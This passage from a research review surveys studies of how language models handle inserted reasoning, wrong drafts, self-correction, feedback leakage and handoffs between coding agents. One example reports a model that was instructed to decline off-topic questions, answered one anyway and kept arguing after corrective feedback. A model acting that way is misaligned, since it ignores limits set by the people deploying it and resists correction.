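In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) inserted text the model had not written into its reasoning instead of its prompt. They tested 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

The first test used problems that a model could already solve. Li and Goyal cut the model's correct reasoning at one of five points, from the beginning to 80% of the way through. They then inserted a passage from the same model's reasoning about a different question and let the model continue. On math problems that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight tries, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. For code, the figure was 59.1%.

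Recovery had little to do with general ability. AM-Thinking-32B had the best math score of the 15 models (82.6%) but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. Training seems to matter more. Small models trained on correct solutions from AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than those trained on solutions from other models, even though their benchmark scores were similar. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer, removed the difference in recovery.

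The inserted passage was about another question, so the test partly measures whether a model remembers which problem it is solving. Insertions at the start did the most harm. Keeping the model's opening paragraph, where it usually restates the question, prevented much of this harm and raised one 32B model's recovery rate from 21.0% to 74.5%. A plausible wrong solution to the right problem is a different challenge, because restating the question would not reveal the error.

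### Whether partial reasoning extends a model's ability

In their second test, Li and Goyal examined whether earlier work by a stronger model lets a model solve problems it can't solve alone. They selected problems that a model had solved at most once in eight tries, placed the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning at the start of the model's own, and let it continue. The math version used ten models, with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B.

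On problems too hard for all ten models, success rates ranged from 3.0% to 9.2%. Rates were higher (19.7% to 35.0%) when each model had its own set of problems, but many of the excerpts already contained the answer. The table shows averages over the ten models for these individual sets.

| Share of the reasoning shown | Problems solved | Excerpts that contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.0% | 6.1% |
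| 40% | 22.6% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| 80% | 38.9% | 33.3% |

As the excerpts got longer, the success rate rose by 24 points and the share of excerpts that revealed the answer rose by 27 points. Most of the improvement could therefore come from models reading the answer in the excerpt, although they sometimes rejected a correct answer they were shown.

Redraws could explain much of the remainder. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, so the models could have solved some of the "unsolvable" problems on another try. Li and Goyal did not report how many of these problems the models solved on new attempts without an excerpt. Without that number, a 15.0% success rate after a short excerpt is weak evidence that the excerpt helped.

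Rates were higher for code, reaching 47.3% on problems that were hard for all the models tested. But Li and Goyal also made seven models answer immediately after the excerpt, with no reasoning of their own. These models averaged 40.6% on their individual sets of problems, compared with 46.7% when they could reason, so most of what they needed was already in the excerpt.

The test gave little evidence that models can build on another model's unfinished reasoning to solve problems beyond their own ability. The excerpts came from stronger models and led towards correct answers, so a failed attempt would usually offer less to build on. But the excerpts contained only reasoning, and a transcript with test results or facts from files could be more useful. The models also had no indication that the text came from a stronger model, and they might have trusted it more if they had known.

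### Whether anchoring fades in stronger models

The scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that wrong drafts stop mattering once a model is good enough. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted errors, false facts and irrelevant text into the reasoning of nine open-weight models. The models nearly always recovered, and larger ones did so more reliably, which offers some support for this idea. Irrelevant or misleading text could still more than triple the length of the reasoning. The support is limited because the insertions were short and all nine models could solve every problem.

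Cheng and colleagues' results have a similar weakness as evidence that anchoring fades in stronger models. They chose problems that were hard for open-weight models, and most of these were easy for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model that can already solve a problem has less use for a draft. A better test would use problems that the stronger models solve only about half the time, with drafts of matching quality. Within the open-weight families, larger size helped little. One wrong draft lowered Qwen3-8B's GPQA score by 20.6 points and Qwen3-32B's by 23.4. In the GPT-OSS family, however, the larger model lost less.

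*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested three strong models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 43 spatial reasoning problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer, and by 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply. For code, the study used 50 problems that each model had failed on its first try, and compared fresh attempts with attempts made after a wrong program. Accuracy was 36% lower after five earlier turns with a wrong program and 45% lower after a wrong suggestion from the user.

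Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost at most 5 points on any math set in Cheng and colleagues' study when shown one wrong draft. The studies' different conditions may explain the difference in results. Cheng and colleagues told the model to check a full solution, while Nam and colleagues gave no hint that the earlier answer might be wrong and limited Gemini's reasoning to 2,048 tokens. In the spatial problems, the model also saw only an answer, with no working to check. A strong model's resistance to a wrong attempt may therefore depend on having a reason to doubt it and enough tokens to reason about it.

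A stronger model may also follow an earlier attempt just as closely but have a smaller drop in performance, as the larger code models in Verma's experiment did. A steady average score can also hide changes in individual answers. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports this for models given irrelevant context, which changed the average scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by at most about two points.

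Tests of other kinds of anchoring on newer models show no steady improvement:

- In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models counted errors in a text after the prompt suggested a number. With a misleadingly low number, GPT-5.4 was more than twice as sensitive as the older GPT-4o, while Gemini 3.1 was barely affected.
- *DERELAB* (2026) changed the facts in logic problems so that the correct answer changed too. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of cases, compared with 2% for the smaller GPT-5-mini.
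- *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that longer reasoning did not reduce numerical anchoring, although it used only five anchoring questions.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) provides the closest evidence on more recent models. It tested frontier models on questions preceded by misleading examples. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, yet it followed the examples in 40% of cases and gave the true answer in 50%. Misleading examples differ from a failed attempt at the problem itself, and none of the wrong-solution experiments above includes a model released in the second half of 2026. The harm from seeing a wrong solution is well established for open-weight reasoning models up to early 2026, but its size in current frontier models is unknown.

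## Studies of critique, feedback and error correction

A failed attempt does less harm if the receiver finds the mistake in it. To do so, the receiver must notice that the answer is wrong (*detection*) and work out what is wrong with it (*diagnosis*). It must then produce a better answer (*repair*). A model can fail at each step by approving a faulty program, blaming the wrong line, or finding the faulty line but introducing a new error when replacing it.

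The first experiments left the model to find its wrong answers, diagnose the errors and repair them, so the final score did not show which step had worked. Later experiments did some of these steps for the model. A model told which of its answers are wrong only has to diagnose and repair them, and one also told exactly what is wrong only has to make the repair.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of two methods from that year that made self-correction popular. A model writes an answer, criticizes it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. The paper tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average improvement of about 20 points.

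That average mixes accuracy with preference. In the dialogue task, judges chose between the first reply and the revised one, and GPT-4's score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. These figures sum to 100%, so the revised reply won about three in four comparisons. In math, where answers are either right or wrong, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.0% and GPT-4's from 92.9% to 93.1%. The weak step was detecting errors, since ChatGPT's critique of 94% of the math solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in math grew to more than 5 points.

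The effect of the critique depended on the task. ChatGPT scored 43.2 at reversing the sentiment of a review when given specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. Its scores for making programs faster were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to whole attempts. After a failure, the model writes a note on what went wrong, then starts over with up to three such notes in the prompt. This way, GPT-4 solved 91.0% of HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, compared with 80.1% in a single attempt. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, an agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials.

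The ALFWorld result is better evidence that the notes help than the HumanEval result, because an ALFWorld agent that restarted without notes stopped improving after six or seven trials. On HumanEval, the method could use several attempts and the baseline had only one. Shinn and colleagues also tested HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, and found that retries without notes solved none of the questions that had failed the first time. This is surprising because the retries were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and resampling normally recovers some failures.

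A smaller experiment separated the effect of the notes from that of the program tests the model wrote for itself. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt, 60% with tests but no notes, 52% with notes but no tests, and 68% with both, a gain of four problems over one attempt. Without tests, the model could not tell when it had finished and broke some programs that already worked.

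### What the early gains depended on

In the HotpotQA experiment, the software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped once they matched. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined the effect of this kind of stopping rule. They had models review and revise their answers for up to two rounds. They first used the answer key to decide when to stop, then repeated the test without it.

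| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised only if wrong | Revised without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

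Every score fell without the answer key, whereas scores can only rise with it because a right answer can never turn into a wrong one. The gains with the key are also less impressive than they look on multiple-choice questions. CommonSenseQA has five options, so guessing at random among the options not yet tried would correct half of the errors in two rounds. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached, and GPT-4 to 91.0%, which is higher than its actual score.

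Huang and colleagues also questioned the baselines. In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Three copies of ChatGPT scored 83.0% on the math problems after two rounds of debate, which took nine responses per problem. A majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

Huang and colleagues' last test used a Self-Refine task in which the model has to write a text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt did not make clear that the text needed all of them, while in the critique prompt the model was asked which ones were missing. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. But when the full requirement was in the first prompt, the model reached 81.8% without any revision, and revising lowered that to 75.1%, so the apparent benefit of self-correction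 had come from instructions missing from the original first prompt.

These tests do not refute every early gain. Huang and colleagues mainly studied reasoning, and they acknowledge that models may be better at judging the style or safety of a text than at finding errors in an argument.

### Does the content of the critique matter?

Graph coloring gives a cleaner test because a simple program can check any answer. The task is to color the points of a network with a limited number of colors so that no two linked points have the same color. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, gave GPT-4 100 of these puzzles.

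| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One answer | 16 |
| Up to 15 revisions, GPT-4 criticizes and decides when to stop | 1 |
| Up to 15 revisions, GPT-4 criticizes but a checking program decides when to stop | 40 |
| Up to 15 revisions, the program reports a bare failure, one error or all errors | about 40 |
| 15 independent answers, the program picks out any correct one | 40 |

GPT-4 did worse with its own critiques than with no revision at all. It produced a correct coloring at some point in 40 of the puzzles, but as a critic it did not recognize any of them. In 39 cases it objected to links that did not exist. These mostly false critiques still did no harm once a reliable program determined when to stop, and listing every error helped no more than saying only that the answer was wrong. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gain came from having more tries and a reliable check. With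 100 puzzles and one model, the study could have missed an advantage of several points for the better critiques, but not one close to the rise from 16 to 40.

By 2024, studies had reported many positive and negative results that seemed to conflict. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the research up to May of that year and found that much of the conflict came from how the experiments were designed.

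Some experiments relied on information that nobody would have in real use, such as the answer key in Reflexion's HotpotQA test. Others gave the first attempt less information than the revision. A system that searches the web only when it revises has this problem, because it could have searched before its first answer. Error messages from running a program don't raise the problem, since the model has to write the program before anything can be run.

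After excluding such cases, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct its own answers in general. The exceptions were tasks whose answers split into parts that the model can check one at a time, such as a list of names. Correction also worked with reliable outside feedback or after training on large sets of examples. They identify the bottleneck as generating feedback, which includes detecting and diagnosing errors. It remained unclear whether correction beats alternatives such as a majority vote, because few studies had compared it with strong baselines.

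### Is revision only another draw?

Tao and colleagues, whose information argument appeared earlier, argue that revising an answer without outside help is only generating it again. To test this, they had people and models answer a question, then showed them an earlier answer that they could keep or change. The earlier answer could be their own, a peer's, or one from the other group. The questions came from three tasks: matching an explanation to a given answer to a math question, reasoning about the timing of events, and guessing a film's star rating from its review.

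| | Math explanations, accuracy | Timing of events, accuracy | Film ratings, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% | 1.76 → 1.86 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% | 2.01 → 2.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% | 1.59 → 2.06 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% | 1.76 → 2.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% | 1.79 → 1.94 |
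| Average person | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% | 2.43 → 2.00 |

People improved on all three tasks. The models hardly changed on the first two and got worse at guessing film ratings, as measured by squared error. Newer models did no better. On the math task, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%, averaged over five runs.

Comparing revised answers with redraws tests the claim directly, and Tao and colleagues did this ten times for each of the five older models. On the math and timing tasks, eight of the ten comparisons showed no significant difference, as the claim predicts. For film ratings, however, revision was significantly worse than a redraw for all five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's squared error was 1.59 when it answered afresh and 2.05 when it revised. The revision prompt or the earlier answer must have changed its ratings, so "re-generation" is too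 simple a description. Equal accuracy on the other tasks also does not prove that revising and redrawing are the same process, since a model that mostly keeps its old answers will score about as well as one that draws new ones.

On the math task, the models also changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. This doesn't establish that they detected errors, because redraws would show the same kind of pattern. A model's wrong answers come largely from questions on which its answers vary from draw to draw. To test for error detection, the study would need to compare these results with the rates at which redraws change right and wrong answers.

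The human gains are also hard to attribute because the experiment had no condition in which people answered a second time without seeing an earlier answer.

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked models a question and then told them to "Think again" nine times. The accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash on math word problems fell from 40.7% to 30.1% at its lowest point. When they repeated the question nine times instead, accuracy changed by at most 2.8 points. The drop therefore seems to come from the request to think again, which implies that something is wrong with the answer.

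He and colleagues model this as a process with two states, right and wrong, in which the repair rate r (wrong to right) and the damage rate d (right to wrong) stay the same at every turn. Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage balance, which happens at

a = r / (r + d).

With a repair rate of 10% and a damage rate of 15%, for example, accuracy drifts towards 40% wherever it started. A model that starts at 80% gets worse and one that starts at 10% gets better, even though both have the same rates. This fits He and colleagues' result on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained roughly 2 points. They suggest that random switching could explain the rise. An improvement on very hard questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can find its errors.

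### When the feedback is good

Models might correct themselves well if someone else found and diagnosed their errors. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten tries at each question, with feedback after every wrong answer. The feedback came from GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback.

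Detailed feedback helped a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with it, and 14 when told only that its answers were wrong. Both conditions allowed the same number of tries, so the difference comes from the feedback's content. But no model used all of the feedback. On AIME, even the best models scored 15 to 25 points below the researchers' estimate for a model that followed every correct piece of feedback.

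On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told they were wrong. With four options, a model that avoided the ones it had already tried would be right by its fourth try, even without understanding any of the feedback.

A model also judged why Claude 3.7 Sonnet still failed some questions after ten tries. It attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures, depending on the task, to "feedback resistance", where Claude did not follow clear and correct feedback. A model that resists feedback in this sense may be unable to apply it. In one task, models had to multiply numbers under an unfamiliar rule, and none got above 20% after ten tries. When Llama 4 models drew 25 answers at a time and discarded those they had already given, they did better but still fell short, so repetition explains only part of the problem. Neither a model's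 confidence nor its familiarity with a subject predicted where it would get stuck, and different models got stuck on different questions.

Yen and colleagues compared feedback with independent tries, giving newer models five tries in each condition. On one set of specialist tasks, no model solved more than about 14% with independent tries, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% with feedback.

Feedback also changed which models looked best. On AdvancedIF, a test of following complicated instructions, Claude Sonnet went from last place with independent tries to a tie for first with feedback. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 33.3 points to 6.7. On HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval, the gap widened from 10.8 points to 51.7. Developers choosing a model for a retry loop should therefore test it in one. In a simulation with ten trial tasks from HumanEval Pro, the model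 chosen by independent tries solved 70.8% of new tasks with feedback, while the model chosen by tries with feedback solved 96.8%.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw its earlier programs and a bare notice that they had failed, its score on the coding tasks was 17 to 26 points higher than with the same number of independent tries. The notice contained almost no information, so the gain must have come from rereading the code or from the revision prompt. The experiment had no null draft to separate the two. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the same treatment changed the score by at most 3.3 points. Across the different kinds of feedback on these tasks, 48% of Qwen's revisions were exact copies of the previous program, while Sonnet never submitted a copy.

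Models also failed to repair their answers in other ways. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs, with instructions to decline questions on other topics. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. After receiving feedback that it should have declined, GPT-5.2 kept arguing about painting in all five tries and changed only the painting job it recommended. Yen and colleagues used another model to judge 842 revisions and found that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some, and 22% addressed none. On tasks with many requirements, even revisions that addressed all of the feedback often failed because the model broke something that had been right before.

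### Feedback that contains part of the answer

The rise from 14% to 50% came mostly from the critic's access to the graders' rubric. Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of these specialist tasks on its first try, and it wrote the critiques for its later tries itself, but it could read the rubric when it wrote them. As noted earlier, critiques written without the rubric helped only about as much as another independent try.

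This is *leakage*, where feedback carries information from the answer key, the hidden tests or the grading rubric to the receiver. It can happen even if the feedback never states the answer. Suppose a problem's answer is 42 and the feedback explains that the first part correctly gives 60, but that the model should have subtracted 18. A filter that looks for "42" will let this through, and the model only has to subtract 18 from 60. The filter in *Feedback Friction* deliberately left such intermediate steps in place to keep the feedback useful. In coding, a failed hidden test that shows the expected output reveals part of what decides the score.

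Leakage from an answer key can make a failed attempt look valuable when it is not. In an invented case, a receiver solves 35 of 100 failed tasks with a null draft, 36 with the real draft, and 70 with the real draft and a critique based on the answer key. If the critique counts as part of the transcript, the content effect is 35 points, all of which appears to come from the sender's attempt. But if the receiver also solves 69 tasks with hints from the same key and no draft, the draft adds only one task. The other 34 come from the key, and reflect neither the sender's exploration nor what the receiver could do alone.

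Experiments can reasonably include feedback based on hidden knowledge because, as Yen and colleagues point out, users often know what is wrong with an answer and tell the model. Their result is a reasonable guide to how Opus might do with a user who knows the requirements and checks every one, but a poor guide to an automated loop without such a user. Kamoi and colleagues apply a useful test here. They ask whether the same information would be available when the system is in use, and whether the model could have had it before its first attempt. A rubric usually fails the second part, because a developer who has one can put it in the original prompt.

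### Is correcting a separate ability?

The word-count experiments in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* largely avoid leakage. The task already states the required length, and the feedback reports only what the model could find by counting. Detection and diagnosis of the error are complete and correct, so the model only has to repair it.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models on three kinds of task: writing to an exact length while keeping certain phrases, placing given words in given positions, and following several rules about sentences at once. After up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger or newer models did not always score higher. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, compared with 56.0% for Qwen3 32B and 69.0% for the much newer Qwen3.7 Plus.

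A model with better first drafts has less to fix, so the researchers also ran the fixed-draft test described earlier. Llama 3.1 8B's large lead over Qwen3 14B in that test was typical. Starting from GLM-4 9B's drafts, Llama succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM 8.3%. Starting from Gemma 2 9B's drafts, Llama succeeded 81.2% of the time and Gemma 25.4%.

To see what went wrong, they gave each model a fixed text, asked it to add or remove varying numbers of words, and measured a single edit. Each model had its own pattern, which held on new texts. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median edit left the word count unchanged for every request from removing 10 words to adding 20. These models received exact feedback but did not make edits of the right size.

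Depending on the task, 79% to 90% of failed runs also contained an exact repeat of an earlier text. In runs that had begun to repeat, the researchers deleted the older drafts and feedback, leaving only the latest draft and its error report. On the length task, this raised the chance of producing something new on the next try by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B, but final success rose by only 11 and 5 points. On other tasks and models, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more common.

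Because the drafts were fixed, the starting text cannot explain the differences, which is good evidence that models differ in how well they repair. But the experiment does not fully separate repairing from writing, because it has no condition with independent tries. Llama may just be good at producing text of a given length, in which case it would do well in that condition too. Yen and colleagues' results fill part of this gap, since the gain from independent tries did not predict the gain from feedback across their models.

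There is also little sign of a single correcting ability that carries over from task to task. Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen3 32B by 49 points on exact length, but the two were level on the combined sentence rules, at 97.3% and 97.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least 98.8% of the time on every kind of task, so the strongest models can act on exact feedback almost without fail when the rules are this simple.

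## Agents that take over another model's unfinished run

When a second coding agent takes over a task partway through, it inherits the first agent's edited files and transcript. The transcript contains both tool results, such as a failed test, and the first agent's reasoning, so the second agent could benefit from the results and still pick up the first agent's mistakes.

In some tasks, the receiver can't start over. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt. A receiver that restarts would pay twice, and one that assumes the job is done would never send the receipt. Coding tasks are easier to study because researchers can restore the original files and give the receiver a fresh start.

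### When a stronger model takes over

Ganz and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with tests that check whether a code change resolves the issue. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. One model in each pair began the task, and the other took over at one of seven steps, where a step is one call to the model. The earliest was a step by which 5% of the first model's solo runs on tasks of similar difficulty had ended, and the latest was a step by which half had ended. On tasks of medium difficulty, Haiku handed over after 35 to 66 steps.

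The receiver always got the files as the sender had left them, along with either the full transcript, a summary written by the sender, a summary written by the receiver, or only a short message that a previous agent had worked on the task. The experiment took 58,000 runs. The table shows the share of issues solved, averaged over the seven switch points.

| | Haiku → Opus | Luna → Sol | Opus → Haiku | Sol → Luna |
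|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 85.8% |
| Files and full transcript | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Files and sender's summary | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Files and receiver's summary | 69.6% | 68.8% | 63.7% | 80.4% |
| Files only | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |

Bringing in the stronger model was better than letting the weaker one finish, but every form of handoff solved fewer issues than the stronger model did alone.

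The files-only runs separate the loss due to the files from the loss due to the transcript. Opus solved 79.2% alone, 72.4% with Haiku's files, and 69.2% with the files and the transcript, so the files account for 6.8 points of its 10-point loss and the transcript for 3.2. For Sol, the files account for 4.0 points and the transcript for 12.2. Both transcript effects are unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% intervals are 1.3 to 5.0 points for Opus and 9.2 to 15.4 for Sol.

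This division depends on the order of subtraction, the same weakness as in the earlier division between scaffold and content. Ganz and colleagues did not test the transcript with the original files. The part credited to the files also includes any effect of the message about a previous agent.

Luna's transcript seems to have done so much harm because Sol treated Luna's run as nearly finished and did little work of its own. Sol averaged 17 steps when it worked alone. After a switch, it took about 15 more steps with only Luna's files, but about 7 with the transcript as well. A summary had almost the same effect, as Sol then took 8 or 9 steps and solved 68.8%, about 11 points less than with the files alone. Since a summary is short, the transcript's length can't be the main problem. Opus, in contrast, took about 27 steps after the switch with or without Haiku's transcript, close to its usual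 31, and the transcript hurt it much less.

Telling the receiving model that a different model had done the earlier work did not solve the problem. When Ganz and colleagues added a notice saying this to the full transcript, Opus's score rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%.

The full transcript was also expensive for the Claude pair, because the receiver has to process it again at every step. A run that switched from Haiku to Opus cost $1.61 on average. Abandoning Haiku's run at the same point and starting Opus afresh would have cost $0.90, including Haiku's abandoned steps, and the solve rate would have been 10 points higher. For the GPT pair, handing over the transcript was cheaper than restarting ($0.36 compared with $0.51), but the solve rate was 16 points lower.

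A transcript may do less harm when it consists mostly of observations. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, which require long web searches, Sol took over Luna's search with the full transcript and recovered 95.8% of the gap between the two models' solo scores. It also needed about three fewer steps than it did alone. The test involved no edited files, and much of what Sol inherited was text from web pages. But web search differs from coding in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation.

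### Switching before the outcome is known

Ganz and colleagues switched models at fixed points, before anyone knew how a run would end, so the receivers inherited unfinished runs, not known failures. The weaker model alone would have solved about 60% of the issues. A real system would more likely switch when a run is in trouble, as TACIT-Switch does by learning from accumulated signs of risk, so its receivers would inherit worse transcripts on average. Ganz and colleagues do not report separate results for the issues that the sender failed to solve alone, so the harm on those could be larger or smaller than the averages in the table.

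The results for every condition also leave out issues that the sender finished before the switch point, because no handoff took place. For the switch from Haiku to Opus, this left an average of 313 of the 500 issues. This exclusion is also why the same model has different solo scores in different columns of the table.

Sol did worse when it took over later in Luna's run. With Luna's transcript, Sol solved 72.3% of issues after the three earliest switch points and 63.9% after the four latest, while its score working alone on the same issues stayed at about 84%. When Sol received only the files, its score fell less, from 81.2% to 78.6%. A longer transcript contains more of Luna's mistakes, but the issues also differed, because only Luna's longest runs reach a late switch point. Luna alone solved 63.2% of the issues in the early group and 55.4% in the late one.

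### When a weaker model takes over

When the weaker model took over from the stronger one, the transcript helped, the same reversal that Ning and colleagues found with short drafts. Haiku solved 54.6% alone, 60.9% with Opus's files, and 65.6% with the files and transcript. Luna solved 63.6% alone, 75.4% with Sol's files, and 81.0% with the files and transcript. Without the transcript, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with Opus's summary, and Luna took twice as many as it did with Sol's, apparently because they had to work out again what the stronger model had already found.

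The files were not always useful without an explanation. On easy issues, Haiku solved 72.8% when it inherited only Opus's edits, about two percentage points less than when it worked alone. Half-finished edits can be hard to interpret, even when a stronger model made them.

### History in the prompt or in a log file

The harm from a weak model's transcript might depend on how the receiver gets it. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) either placed the sender's history directly in the receiver's prompt or saved it as a log file and advised the receiver to read the last entries first. They compared the two methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers varied command-line work, and DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long programming tasks.

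The weaker model was Qwen3.8-27B. Li and colleagues recorded its complete run on each task, replayed its actions up to 30% or 75% of the way through, and let a stronger model continue from there. Every task therefore had a handoff, even if Qwen's run was short. Qwen alone solved 29.2% of the DeepSWE tasks, so about seven in ten of these runs had failed. That makes this test closer to a true second attempt than the SWE-bench test. The table shows the stronger models' DeepSWE scores.

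| Receiver | Alone | 30%, in prompt | 30%, log file | 75%, in prompt | 75%, log file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 61.1% | 51.3% | 62.8% | 38.9% | 53.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.5% | 47.8% | 62.0% | 37.2% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1% | 73.5% | 70.8% | 58.4% | 67.3% |

Kimi's score fell by half when it took over late with Qwen's history in the prompt. With the log file, Kimi lost 13 fewer points, perhaps because it could look up facts in the file without reading all of Qwen's reasoning, but it still scored 23 points lower than it did alone. Without a files-only condition, it isn't clear how much of the remaining loss came from Qwen's edits.

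Sol is the exception, scoring slightly higher when it took over after Qwen had completed 30% of a run than when it worked alone. It scored 68.1% alone, 70.8% with the log file, and 73.5% with the history in the prompt. But the gain with the log file is only three tasks (80 versus 77), and each condition had only one run per task. Li and colleagues also list a second solo score for Sol at the same reasoning setting, 71.7%, which is higher than the log-file score. GLM's two solo scores, 61.1% and 69.0%, differ by nine tasks. These results suggest that an early handoff from Qwen did Sol no clear harm, but they don't establish that it helped. On Terminal-Bench, Sol scored 87.6% alone, 89.9% after an early handoff with the log file, and 83.2% with the history in the prompt.

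Strong senders again helped a weak receiver a great deal. Qwen solved 29.2% of the DeepSWE tasks alone. When it took over from Kimi after 30% of the run, it solved 69.9% with the history in its prompt and 56.6% with the log file. The log file, which was safer for strong receivers, was therefore worse for Qwen here. When Sol was the sender, the log file was slightly better at both handoff points on DeepSWE. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because Sol does not reveal its full reasoning, which leaves less in the prompt for Qwen to use.

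Li and colleagues also looked at tasks on which Qwen failed after one handoff but succeeded after a slightly later one. In one such task, writing a file-compression program, GLM's encoder was still broken at the later handoff, but GLM had traced the fault to how the program handled the signs of numbers. Qwen then rewrote the encoder correctly. Qwen probably benefited from the diagnosis rather than the code. Because the researchers chose cases in which the later handoff succeeded, these examples show how unfinished work can help but not how often it does.

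### Records that save work more than they raise success

Many handoffs are between models of similar ability, for example when one agent runs out of time and another resumes its task. In *Handoff Debt*, Qwen3.6-27B began 75 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and, if a test had failed, after its next edit. This gave 181 starting points. From each one, three receiving agents continued with the files alone, with the full transcript, with a written summary, or with notes in a fixed format.

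| Receiver | Solved, files only | Solved, full transcript | Median events, files only | Median events, full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 46.4% | 52.5% | 99 | 41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5% | 49.2% | 49 | 21 |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 34.3% | 49.2% | 175 | 73 |

The transcript cut the median number of events (agent actions and tool outputs) by more than half for every receiver, because receivers didn't have to reread files and rerun tests to find out what Qwen had done. The first prompt was about 12 times as long as with the files alone, but receivers processed 50% to 59% fewer input tokens over the whole run. Summaries and fixed-format notes also saved work, but they clearly raised success only for Devstral.

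The gains in success also overstate how much the transcript helped receivers finish the work. At 61 of the 181 starting points, Qwen had already solved the task, and the receiver only had to avoid breaking it. Devstral solved 27 more cases with the transcript than with the files alone. Of these, 12 were unfinished, 11 were already solved, and 4 were cases where Qwen's edits had broken something that used to work. When Qwen was the receiver, the transcript helped it finish only 4 more of the 110 unfinished tasks.

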